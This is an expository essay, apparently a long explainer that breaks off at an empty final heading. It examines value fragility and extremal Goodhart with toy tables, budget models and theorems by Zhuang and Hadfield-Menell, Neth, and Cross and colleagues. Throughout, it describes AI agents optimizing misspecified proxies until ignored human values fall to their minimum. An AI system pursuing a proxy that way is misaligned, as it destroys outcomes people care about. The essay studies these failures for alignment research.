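# Value fragility and extremal Goodhart as claims about most errors in values and most optimal states

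## What do the two claims say, and what does each one count?

Value fragility and extremal Goodhart are claims about what happens when a powerful agent pursues a goal that is close to the right one but not identical to it. Both come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Value fragility is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would have almost none of the value it could have had. Extremal Goodhart is the claim that the states of the world that score highest on a stand-in for what people want tend to be bad. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control.

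Writers on AI risk often use the two claims together, for instance to argue that a superintelligent system in control of the world would leave nothing people care about. Each claim involves an implicit count. Values can be slightly wrong in many ways, and the first claim is about whether a few or nearly all of these errors would be ruinous. There are usually many highest-scoring states too, and the second claim is about whether most of them are bad or fine. The difference between counting errors and counting states is easier to see in a small example than in prose.

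### A world with four states

Suppose the world can end up in only four states. *True utility* is the function that scores each state by what people value. A *proxy* is a function that an agent optimizes in place of true utility, and a *perturbation* is a change to true utility that produces a nearby proxy. The table gives invented numbers for true utility and four proxies, with the altered entries in bold. A true utility of 0 means the future contains nothing people value.

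| State | True utility | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 | Proxy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing: varied lives, consciously lived | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Modest: the same with a little less variety | 9 | 9 | 9 | **5** | 9 |
| Replay: one peak experience, repeated forever | 1 | **11** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty: busy machines, nobody conscious | 0 | 0 | **11** | 0 | **9** |
| *State that a maximizer picks* | Flourishing | Replay | Empty | Flourishing | Flourishing |
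| *Regret* | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A *maximizer* is an agent that brings about whichever state scores highest. *Regret* is the best attainable true utility minus the true utility obtained. A maximizer using Proxy 1 picks Replay, which has a true utility of 1 when 10 was attainable, so its regret is 9. Proxy 4 overrates Empty by nine points, but this causes no regret because Empty still doesn't score highest.

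Every proxy in the table agrees with true utility in three states out of four. For now, calling a proxy's errors "small" means only that it is wrong in one state. That use of the word is debatable, because Proxy 2 is off by eleven points in that state, which is more than the whole range of true utility.

If each proxy gets equal weight, half of these errors are ruinous. But someone who thinks designers are especially likely to make the mistakes behind Proxies 1 and 2 could put 45 per cent on each of those and 5 per cent on each of the others, which makes 90 per cent of the errors, by weight, ruinous. A rule that assigns sizes or probabilities to sets is called a *measure*, and "most" has no definite meaning without one. Equal weights are an obvious default for four proxies, but infinite sets have no such default. For example, among squares with sides of up to one metre, those with sides under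 50 centimetres fill half the range of side lengths but only a quarter of the range of areas, so either fraction is a reasonable answer to how many of the squares are that small.

### Yudkowsky's argument and what his examples support

The first claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He imagines an objector who would gladly leave the galaxy to strange beings with goals of their own. He replies that he would welcome such beings too, but that a future with them is one where things have gone right. If the inheritance fails, he expects something dull and repetitive.

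Yudkowsky argues that valuable things appear because some agent values them and acts to bring them about. Without that agent, nothing else in the universe works toward them. He also argues that we can't count on other minds to arrive at human values independently. He describes human boredom, the desire for steady novelty for its own sake, as a particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce. A different kind of agent might explore only as much as is useful, then repeat the best option it has found. An agent whose utility function lacks boredom has no reason to see this as a flaw and fix it, because it judges only by the utility function it already has. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is not a full defence, which he says would take him back through three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias.

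The essay does give examples. In the first, a mind has nearly all of human value except boredom, and it spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. In the second, a mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In the third, the converse case, an agent makes real discoveries but nobody conscious exists to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this case is possible. Replay and Empty in the table are the first and third cases, and Proxies 1 and 2 are simplified versions of the value functions that lead to them.

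From these cases he concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would leave the future without value. He then adds, "Not every single blow will shatter all value". The examples, if one accepts them, therefore show only that *some* changes are ruinous, and each involves a rather special kind of change, the complete removal of something central.

The headline claim is far broader and concerns a different population. It covers every goal system without detailed inheritance from human morals, and the great majority of those are nowhere near human values. Yudkowsky's one explicit claim about "most" of something in *Value is Fragile* is similarly broad. He writes that the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers (agents that choose whatever has the highest probability-weighted utility) would stop exploring and repeat their best option. That may be true, but a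 claim about most possible value functions leaves open what happens in the small neighbourhood around the human one.

Readers often remember the argument by a comparison with telephone numbers, which comes from MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), not the 2009 essay. According to the comparison, getting a goal system 90 per cent right does not yield 90 per cent of the value, any more than dialling nine digits out of ten correctly reaches somebody 90 per cent similar to Yudkowsky. Taken literally, this is much stronger than the examples. All ninety one-digit misdials of a ten-digit number fail, so the comparison implies that *all* small errors in values are ruinous. The next sentence of the paper returns to the "some" claim, that there are "multiple dimensions" whose elimination would remove almost all value. The comparison also depends on neighbouring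 telephone numbers belonging to unrelated people, and it is disputed whether neighbouring value functions have unrelated best states.

The same MIRI page contains a less often quoted exception for cases where the AI works out the values by modelling and idealizing how people decide, instead of having designers write them down directly. In such cases, according to MIRI, small differences in good intentions may not matter much, and two projects whose researchers differ by 20 per cent in kindness could end up with about equally good futures. These differences are upstream of the value function, not in the function itself, so even for fragility's original proponents, the effect of a small error depends largely on where it occurs.

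Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Complexity of value*, last updated in 2016, is the closest he comes to a claim about most small errors. He imagines an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1000 bytes long, and writes that the value the corresponding AI creates falls off rapidly as the specification is mutated. An AI with only 950 of the bytes "may end up creating 0% of the value rather than 95%". This sounds like a claim about mutations in general, but it lacks a measure, because he doesn't specify the encoding or whether the fifty lost bytes are random or chosen. His example is again an AI that understood everything except the need for a conscious observer.

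The same entry also claims that human values resist compression into a simple rule. To support this, he notes that fewer than one in 1024 strings of 1000 bytes compress to 990 bytes. (The true fraction is far smaller, because there are 2⁸⁰ times as many 1000-byte strings as 990-byte strings.) The count includes every 1000-byte string and weights them equally. He offers no comparable count for fragility, and the compression argument cannot replace one, because even if a value function is long and irregular, the functions close to it might still all have the same best future.

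The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the generalization explicit in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He writes that readers tend to take from Yudkowsky the lesson that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to valueless or horrible places. He then extends this to any two agents, A and B. If their values differ slightly on reflection (after each has thought its values through and made them consistent), he says one should expect *by default* that a future optimized very intensely for A's values will be quite low in value according to B. "By default" allows exceptions. He gives the example of one goal to make at least one paperclip and another to make as many as possible, where a world ideal for the second goal also fully satisfies the first.

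Stated this way, the claim applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss or experience machines, which Yudkowsky counts as worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree on much in daily life but would steer an optimized universe toward opposite ends. If slight differences in values are enough, most humans are paperclip maximizers relative to one another. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion; he thinks a great many humans would do much better than paperclips. But anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which slight differences are harmless, and can then no longer make the claim about all of them.

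### Extremal Goodhart

Carlsmith's argument for the general claim runs through the second of the two ideas. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that proxies break under optimization through at least four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, worked the scheme out. In their set-up a regulator cares about a goal G(s) defined on states s, can only observe a metric M(s), and permits just those states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. In the vocabulary used here G is true utility and M is the proxy, and raising c is one way of applying *optimization pressure*. They define the four types as follows:

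- *Regressional Goodhart*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the winner's true utility is predictably lower than its score (decision theorists study a close relative, the optimizer's curse).
- *Extremal Goodhart*: selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal Goodhart*: the regulator's own intervention on the proxy breaks the link that made it informative.
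- *Adversarial Goodhart*: other agents with goals of their own exploit the regulator's choice of proxy.

Height and basketball show how regressional and extremal Goodhart differ. A team that drafts on height alone will get good players but not the best ones, which is regressional Goodhart. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. His case is extremal because the usual trend between height and basketball ability no longer holds at that height, not because of noise around the trend. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

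Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to an extremal failure. In *model insufficiency*, the proxy simplifies the true relationship but fits the observed region. For example, someone fits a straight line because the higher-order terms are tiny in the data, and selection then moves the world to where those terms dominate. In a *change in regime*, the proxy may be exactly right in the region where people learned it, but a different process takes over outside that region. For example, an instrument might read wind speed correctly up to its design tolerance and too low beyond it. Their simple model of regime change is G = M + x when M is at most some value a, and G = M + y when M is above a.

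That model does not by itself imply that the top-scoring states are bad. If y is well below x, true utility drops as the proxy passes a, but then rises one for one with the proxy. The highest-scoring states are worse than those just below a only if this later rise is smaller than the drop. Under the definition, worlds where the proxy is extreme *may* be very different from ordinary ones, which does not imply that most of them are worse.

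An earlier example from Garrabrant is stronger. Proxy and true utility are positively correlated and have a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, cut off so that all possible points lie inside a disk. Suppose we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy score. At first, drawing more points raises both its proxy score and its true utility. With enough draws, however, the chosen point approaches the point on the disk's edge where the proxy is highest and true utility is zero, because the boundary now matters more than the correlation. Stronger selection therefore loses the gains from moderate selection, but true utility falls only to that of an average point.

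How bad that is depends on what an average point is worth, and Carlsmith's argument for fragility relies on this. He argues that two utility functions may correlate within a restricted search space, but that the correlation breaks down in the far larger space that extreme optimization searches. A state's maximal score on the wrong function then gives no information about its true utility, so you should expect it to be worth as much as a random point. To most people, a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth very little. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument isn't airtight and that someone would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument also needs a measure over states, because the average depends on how they are weighted. In the table, a state drawn with equal weights is worth 5 on average, half the maximum. If Empty gets 97 per cent of the weight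 and the others 1 per cent each, on the grounds that matter can form lifeless arrangements in vastly more ways, the average falls to 0.2.

"Bad" also needs a comparison point. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a *weak* form, in which over-optimizing the metric is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal (how often very large errors occur) determines which form appears. Extremal Goodhart is a reason for alarm only if something like the strong form holds, but the mechanism Manheim and Garrabrant describe is compatible with either.

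### Some, most and all

The proxy is U + δ, where U is true utility and δ is a perturbation, and s(δ) is the state where the proxy is highest. Value fragility concerns what happens as the error δ varies while optimization stays strong. In its "most" form, U(s(δ)) is a tiny fraction of the best attainable true utility for most δ in a set of perturbations that count as small, where "most" is defined by a measure on that set. The "some" form requires this for at least one δ in the set, and the "all" form requires it for every δ in the set.

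In extremal Goodhart, the proxy P is fixed and the state varies. For a small margin m, the *near-optimal set* contains every state whose score on P is within m of the maximum. The "most" form of the claim is that most of this set, under a given measure on states, has low true utility.

The live disagreements are about the "most" form of each claim. For fragility, the "all" and "some" forms are easy to settle. "All" is false, because adding one point to the score of every state is an error that doesn't change which state scores highest. "Some" is almost trivially true if an error may be large in a single state, because raising any worthless state's score above the rest makes the maximizer choose it. Yudkowsky's examples are more interesting because a designer might really make those mistakes, but they are still individual examples and support only "some". For extremal Goodhart, one good state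 in the near-optimal set refutes "all" for that proxy, and one bad state establishes "some".

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* defines one value function as catastrophic for another only if unlimited optimization drives expected human value to its minimum for *all* initial priors and *all* optimizers. This definition quantifies over starting beliefs and methods of search, so it leaves open how many value functions near the human one are catastrophic.

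Neither "most" claim implies the other, as the table shows. I use a margin of two points and count a state as bad if its true utility is 1 or less. The first example puts 45 per cent of the weight on each of Proxies 1 and 2, 5 per cent on each of the others, and equal weights on the four states. Fragility holds because Proxies 1 and 2 each give their highest score to a bad state, which a maximizer would choose, so nine errors in ten are ruinous. But the near-optimal set of Proxy 1 is Replay, Flourishing and Modest, of which only Replay is bad. For Proxies 2 and 4 the set is Flourishing, Modest and Empty, of which only Empty is bad, and for Proxy 3 it is Flourishing alone. Most near-optimal states are therefore good under all four proxies, and the extremal Goodhart claim fails.

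If we reverse the weights on the proxies, so that 3 and 4 get 45 per cent each, and let Empty take up 97 per cent of the states, then nine errors in ten cause no loss and fragility fails. But extremal Goodhart holds for Proxy 4, because about 98 per cent of its near-optimal set is Empty. A perfect maximizer with Proxy 4 still picks Flourishing and has no regret. An agent that picks at random, by the same measure, among the states within two points of the top ends up in Empty about 98 times out of 100.

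## Is dropping one value different from getting every value slightly wrong?

Each error in the four-state world changed the score of a single state, whereas Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human value, such as boredom. A *subset proxy* leaves out at least one feature that people care about. A *tradeoff proxy* includes all such features but gives them different relative weights than people do. A budget split between two goods shows why these two errors can lead to very different losses.

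### Splitting a budget

An agent has a budget of 1 to divide among several goods, and xᵢ is the share it spends on good i. True utility is

U(x) = Σ wᵢ log xᵢ

where log is the natural logarithm. The weights wᵢ are positive, add up to 1, and express how much people care about each good. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, because doubling the spending on a good adds the same amount of utility whether the good started with 1 per cent of the budget or 40. Utility also falls without limit as the share of any good approaches zero.

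The agent's proxy has the same form but different weights, vᵢ. Extra spending on good i raises the proxy at the rate vᵢ/xᵢ, and the agent shifts money toward the goods with the highest rates until all the rates are equal. Since the weights and the shares both add up to 1, this happens only at x = v, so the agent spends on each good exactly the fraction that its weights assign. An agent with the right weights would choose x = w. The regret is therefore

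Σ wᵢ log wᵢ − Σ wᵢ log vᵢ = Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/vᵢ)

Statisticians call this quantity the relative entropy of w from v, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and use it to measure how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when v equals w and positive otherwise.

A loss of 0.02 on a logarithmic scale is easier to interpret as a share of the budget. An agent with the right weights but only a fraction c of the budget loses log(1/c), so a loss of r is as bad as throwing away a fraction 1 − e⁻ʳ of the budget. The table gives both numbers for two goods that people value equally, w = (0.5, 0.5).

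| Agent's weights v | Loss | Equivalent share of budget wasted |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.02 | 2% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.51 | 40% |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.61 | 80% |
| (1, 0) | unbounded | 100% |

Moderate errors are cheap. At the best split, the last penny is worth the same in every good, so moving a few pennies around costs almost nothing. For small errors the loss is roughly half the sum of (vᵢ − wᵢ)²/wᵢ, which means that an error one tenth the size does one hundredth of the damage. Adding more goods doesn't change this. If every weight is within 20 per cent of its true value, the loss never exceeds 0.0204, whether there are two goods or two million. (In the worst case, goods with half the total weight are 20 per cent too high and the rest 20 per cent too low.)

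Dropping a good entirely is different from getting its weight slightly wrong, even if people care little about it. If its true weight is 1 per cent and the agent gives it zero, the agent spends nothing on it and true utility has no lower limit. This holds only if spending on the good really falls to zero. If the good is guaranteed even a millionth of the budget, the loss is only 0.08, equivalent to wasting 8 per cent of the budget. The row for (0.99, 0.01) also shows the loss from dropping one of two equally important goods when that good is still guaranteed 1 per cent of the budget.

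In this model, adding a value does much less harm than dropping one. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.1 to an extra good that people don't care about, and keeps the other weights in the same proportions. It wastes 10 per cent of the budget, for a loss of 0.11.

Dropping a value can do little harm if utility is linear, meaning there are no diminishing returns. Suppose true utility is 0.51x₁ + 0.49x₂. The best plan puts the whole budget into the first good and scores 0.51. An agent whose values omit the first good puts everything into the second and scores 0.49, so dropping the larger value loses only about 4 per cent. Dropping the smaller one loses nothing, because the best plan ignores it. The loss can still be large if the weights are less even: with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, dropping the larger value would lose 89 per cent. In either case, linear utility makes extreme allocations correct,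 so an outcome that ignores one value completely isn't necessarily a mistake.

The blog post *When Goodharting is optimal* makes the related argument that some seemingly clear Goodhart failures are optimal behaviour. Its example is a robot that can step left or right and has two candidate reward functions, each of which rewards every turn spent in a particular square. The post argues that people fear such results because they implicitly know something about the reward that they haven't managed to include. They may know, for example, that returns diminish. Someone who dislikes an all-or-nothing split of the budget probably doesn't have linear utility.

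### Ignored features go to their minimum

The logarithm is only one function. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; presented at NeurIPS 2020) studies subset proxies in a much more general model. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. A robot receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each of those. It then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states on which the proxy approaches its highest possible value. The model contains no other assumption about how the robot optimizes.

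Their first theorem is that if the path settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose an ignored attribute were still above its bound. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the robot could use to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been the best one for the robot.

The key assumption is that lowering *any* attribute always frees resources. This is reasonable for a fixed budget of money or attention, but less so when the ignored attribute helps produce the ones the proxy includes. If a factory's output depends on healthy workers, a manager who cares only about output will keep them fairly healthy.

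Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they put only those two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off, then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern whichever pair of attributes the proxy included.

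The eventual loss in this example is modest. The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes the sum of only two attributes stops reducing the other two at zero, because squaring makes negative amounts use up resources too. It ends at a total of about 14.1, which is 29 per cent below the best. Leaving out one attribute would reduce the total by 13 per cent, and leaving out three would halve it. These losses are real, but Yudkowsky was worried about much larger ones.

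The first theorem doesn't establish any worse outcome, but a second theorem does so under a condition on U and C together. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is *compact*, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you keep pushing the world in one direction, it eventually becomes either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *u-costly* if it is certain to bring true utility down to u or below in the long run. Their theorem states that the condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every subset proxy and every attribute the proxy ignores, optimization is u-costly once the lower bound of that attribute is low enough.

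Compactness is enough because it guarantees that one state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with true utility of at least u, where u can be any level, even a terrible one. If the lower bound permits, the robot can then lower an ignored attribute a little further and raise one that the proxy counts, reaching a state with a higher proxy score than any in that group. Any state with a proxy score close enough to the maximum over all feasible states must therefore have true utility below u.

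This condition separates the two budget examples. With logarithms, the splits worth at least u form a compact set, because giving any good too little pushes utility below u. (Logarithms exist only for positive amounts, so the example illustrates the theorem without strictly satisfying its assumptions.) With linear utility, if we allow negative amounts as the model does, an agent can go into debt on the good with weight 0.49 to buy more of the one with weight 0.51. Each unit moved adds 0.02 to true utility, without limit, so the set is not compact, and optimizing a proxy that counts only the good with weight 0.51 keeps raising true utility.

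Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. Utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and an extra unit of any attribute must always cost at least some fixed positive amount. They call the extra utility an attribute yields per unit of extra cost its *sensitivity*. Sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows and must eventually shrink to zero, which is again a condition of diminishing returns.

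The second theorem is an "all" claim in the previous section's sense. Given compactness and low enough bounds, *every* subset proxy is ruinous, so we don't need to choose a measure to describe what most of them do. But the theorem covers only errors of omission, and only when the robot can take resources from what it ignores. If the robot somehow held every ignored attribute at its starting level, and the proxy matched true utility at those levels, every gain on the proxy would be an equal gain in true utility.

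Even without that restriction, a proxy that covers only some attributes can be useful for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and the agent doesn't waste resources, small moves that raise the proxy also raise true utility. Suppose that two goods matter equally, with logarithmic utility, and currently receive 30 and 70 per cent of the budget. The good with 30 per cent has the higher sensitivity, so we tell an agent to increase only that good. True utility rises until the split is even, then falls. It is back at its starting level when that good reaches 70 per cent, and it keeps falling without limit if the agent continues.

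### How low is the floor?

Much of the second theorem depends on the phrase "low enough". A NeurIPS (2020) review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* summarized the result as roughly that an optimal agent will perform arbitrarily poorly if some region of the space is arbitrarily poor. The philosopher Sven Neth develops this complaint and adds another in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which also introduces the term "subset proxy". Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail.

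Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, for a total of about 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, this makes it worse. If it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, this improves it, even though the compactness condition holds. Neth writes, "The lower bound rescues us." The theorem describes what happens when beauty can fall far enough, but in this example it can't fall below zero.

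If the floor on beauty were lowered to −10, the agent would push beauty down to it. Happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would fall to about −5.7. A human planner would stop long before that, but the agent has no reason to, because its proxy gives beauty no weight.

Neth argues that compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If U never falls below some number, then every state is better than any level u beneath that number, so the set in the condition contains every state with C(s) ≤ 0. That set extends infinitely toward less and less of everything, so it isn't compact. Yet it is reasonable for utility to have a lower bound, and unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty. As an example, Neth applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps all numbers into the range from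 0 to 1, to x + y. Compactness then fails, but the best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and maximizing happiness still leads to the same corner.

He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is at its maximum, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. Since maximizing a subset proxy drives all the ignored features to their minimum, Minimal Balance guarantees that the proxy's best state does not maximize true utility. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves the world worse off than if the agent had done nothing. In the happiness example, Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3) and fails for a start at (2, 2), which matches the outcome in each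 case.

Minimal Balance does not follow from compactness. Suppose the proxy counts only beauty, true utility is x + 2y, and happiness takes eight times as many resources as before, so that the constraint becomes 8·2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Compactness holds, but happiness now takes so many resources that the best feasible state has none of it, and maximizing the proxy leads to that same state.

Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over fixed resources. A proxy represents only some of the bargainers, and a good bargain would seldom leave the others with nothing. For Actual Balance, he gives the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. Many more papers might justify a small drop in each paper's significance, but no number of papers makes up for significance at its minimum. Both conditions seem plausible to me for most things people care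 about, and they require much less of the utility function than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank.

Because the condition uses only the ranking of states, it doesn't measure how much utility a failure loses. The linear budget with weights 0.51 and 0.49 satisfies Actual Balance for an agent that ignores the first good and starts from an even split, but the agent only lowers true utility from 0.50 to 0.49. In the happiness example, the proxy loses 36 per cent of the maximum when utility is x + y, but about 1.3 per cent when utility is the sigmoid, which ranks all states in the same order. Neth does define two measures of size, which require more than a ranking. *Ideal proxy loss* is regret as defined in the previous section, and *actual proxy loss* is the drop from the status quo. From a start at (3, 3)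 they are about 2.40 and 1.75. From (2, 2) the ideal loss is the same, but the actual loss is −0.25, a gain. Finding and maximizing true utility is worthwhile if doing so would use up less utility than the ideal loss.

Value fragility needs a much stronger version of Actual Balance, in which every feasible state with the ignored feature at its minimum is worth almost nothing compared with the best. Yudkowsky's cases are claims of this form. For example, the minimum for consciousness is zero, and he expects readers to agree that a world without any would be worthless. If they do, the first theorem extends his example to *every* proxy in the model that ignores consciousness. The argument is then weakest at the step from ignoring consciousness to eliminating it, which requires that conscious beings always use up something the agent could use better elsewhere.

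### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

None of this covers an agent that cares about everything on the list. Neth mentions such proxies but sets them aside. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies them and coins the name "tradeoff proxy". (It also studies finite and continuous worlds in which the proxy may be badly wrong in a few states.) In its attributes framework, true utility is a continuous function of a list of attributes and rises with each one. The agent is assumed to be trained well enough that its own value function is also continuous and rises with each of the same attributes. The two functions can differ only in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

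Their result concerns the *Pareto-optimal* points, those from which no attribute can rise without another falling. Suppose that the attributes can take only a bounded range of values. By their Theorem 6.1, there is a tradeoff proxy whose unlimited optimization pushes expected true utility to some level η or below if and only if at least one Pareto-optimal point has a true utility of η or less. (As with the definition of catastrophe in the previous section, this must happen for all starting beliefs and all methods of search. If the region lacks part of its boundary, the missing boundary points count too.)

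One direction of the proof is easy. A tradeoff proxy increases with every attribute, so its highest-ranked point must be Pareto-optimal. If all Pareto-optimal points are better than η, the proxy cannot lead to anything as bad as η. For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take any Pareto-optimal point, however bad, and build a proxy that ranks it first. No other feasible point has at least as much of every attribute, so the region of points that do touches the feasible region only at its corner, which is the chosen point. They draw a surface that wraps closely around this corner and bends just enough for the proxy to rise with every attribute. All points on this surface get the same proxy score, and the rest of the feasible region lies below it.

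The paper's example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients and serve fewer, better meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more. The feasible combinations form a region with a curved outer edge, and every point on that edge is Pareto-optimal. At one end of the edge, the agent has sacrificed satisfaction completely to serve more meals. By the theorem, some proxy that values both attributes ranks this point highest. An agent with that proxy would still prefer happier customers if the number of meals stayed the same, but it never judges the gain in satisfaction to be worth the meals it would have to give up.

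An agent that counted only meals would end up at the same point. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent that optimizes a subset proxy and settles down also ends at a Pareto-optimal point, because it leaves no resources unused. When the feasible region is bounded, Theorem 6.1 therefore implies that some tradeoff proxy leads to the same point, so an agent that cares about every value can do any harm that an agent can do by forgetting one.

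The size of that harm depends on the worst Pareto-optimal point. In the linear budget, every way of spending the full amount scores between 0.49 and 0.51, so no tradeoff proxy can reduce true utility by more than 4 per cent. In Neth's example, the worst Pareto-optimal points are the two corners, where the total is 4.25. A tradeoff proxy can take true utility to its absolute minimum only if the worst feasible state is also Pareto-optimal. Cross and colleagues show that this requires a feasible region containing a point that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other, such as the far corner of a tilted rhombus. They call this "possible, but not terribly natural". At the opposite extreme, one state has the most of every attribute, so every tradeoff proxy picks it and no true utility is lost.

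The theorem doesn't limit how far the proxy's tradeoffs can be from the true ones, so the proxies it supplies may be more than *slightly* wrong. To reach the split (0.99, 0.01) in the logarithmic budget, the agent must value one good 99 times as much as another that people consider equally important. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such proxies exist, and that finding out how likely they are requires first specifying a probability distribution over proxies. Their result is therefore weaker than the theorem about omissions, which covers every proxy that omits a value.

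We can test random errors in the logarithmic budget by drawing the agent's weight on the first of two equally important goods uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent wastes the equivalent of more than half the budget in about 13 per cent of draws, and more than nine tenths in only 0.5 per cent. With a thousand equally important goods and weights drawn uniformly from all the possibilities, the loss is nearly always close to 0.58, equivalent to wasting 44 per cent. That is a large loss, but the agent's priorities are completely random, and it still puts the equivalent of more than half the budget to good use. However, a uniform draw never produces a weight of exactly zero, so this test excludes one of the most common mistakes a designer can make, which is forgetting something altogether.

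## If an approximation is close everywhere, can maximizing it go badly wrong?

In the four-state world, Proxy 2 was wrong in only one state, but there it was off by eleven points. A stricter definition of a small error requires the proxy to be *uniformly close* to true utility, meaning that the two differ by at most a fixed amount e in every possible state, including states nobody has seen. An agent that maximizes such a proxy ends up in a state whose true utility is within 2e of the maximum.

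### Why the loss is at most 2e

Let U be true utility and P the proxy. Let x be the state with the highest true utility and y the state with the highest proxy score, which is the one the agent picks. Then

U(y) ≥ P(y) − e ≥ P(x) − e ≥ U(x) − 2e

The first step holds because the proxy overrates y by at most e, the second because no state has a higher proxy score than y, and the third because the proxy underrates x by at most e.

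The loss reaches 2e when both errors are as large as possible and have opposite signs. Flourishing has a true utility of 10 and Modest has 9. With e = 0.5, a proxy can give both a score of 9.5, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of Modest loses 1 point. For the agent to choose Replay, which is worth 1, the proxy must be wrong by at least 4.5 points somewhere, and for it to choose Empty, by at least 5.

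The bound also holds for plans with uncertain results, which are the kind real agents usually choose. Decision theorists model these plans as *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to states. A lottery's expected score is a probability-weighted average, and averaging errors of at most e can't produce an error larger than e. The expected proxy score is therefore within e of expected true utility for every lottery, and the same three steps apply. This assumes that the agent's probabilities are right, since an agent with good values but false beliefs about its plans can still cause a disaster.

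The bound holds for every perturbation that stays within e. If 2e is small relative to what is at stake, none of these perturbations is ruinous, so no measure over them can make most of them ruinous. Extremal Goodhart also fails under any measure over states, because every state whose proxy value is within m of the maximum has a true utility within 2e + m of the best.

Anyone who defends value fragility therefore needs another sense of "slightly wrong". One option is to count changes to a written description of the values, as Yudkowsky did with his mutated bytes. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note, gives the extreme case of putting a minus sign in front of a value function, which is essentially a one-bit change but produces the worst possible optimized outcome. This is consistent with the bound, because on a scale from 0 to 1 the reversed function gives the best state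 0 and the worst state 1, an error as large as the whole range. The same note points out that small changes usually have small effects. If values are something like a convex loss function, which has a single bowl-shaped valley, a slight change in its parameters moves the best point only slightly.

Uniform closeness is sufficient for a small loss but not necessary. In the logarithmic budget example, an agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.5 lost only 0.02, even though the gap between its proxy and true utility grows without limit as either good's share approaches zero. Guaranteeing each good 1 per cent of the budget caps the gap at 0.46, which bounds the loss at 0.92, about 45 times the actual loss.

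### Approximation and generalization

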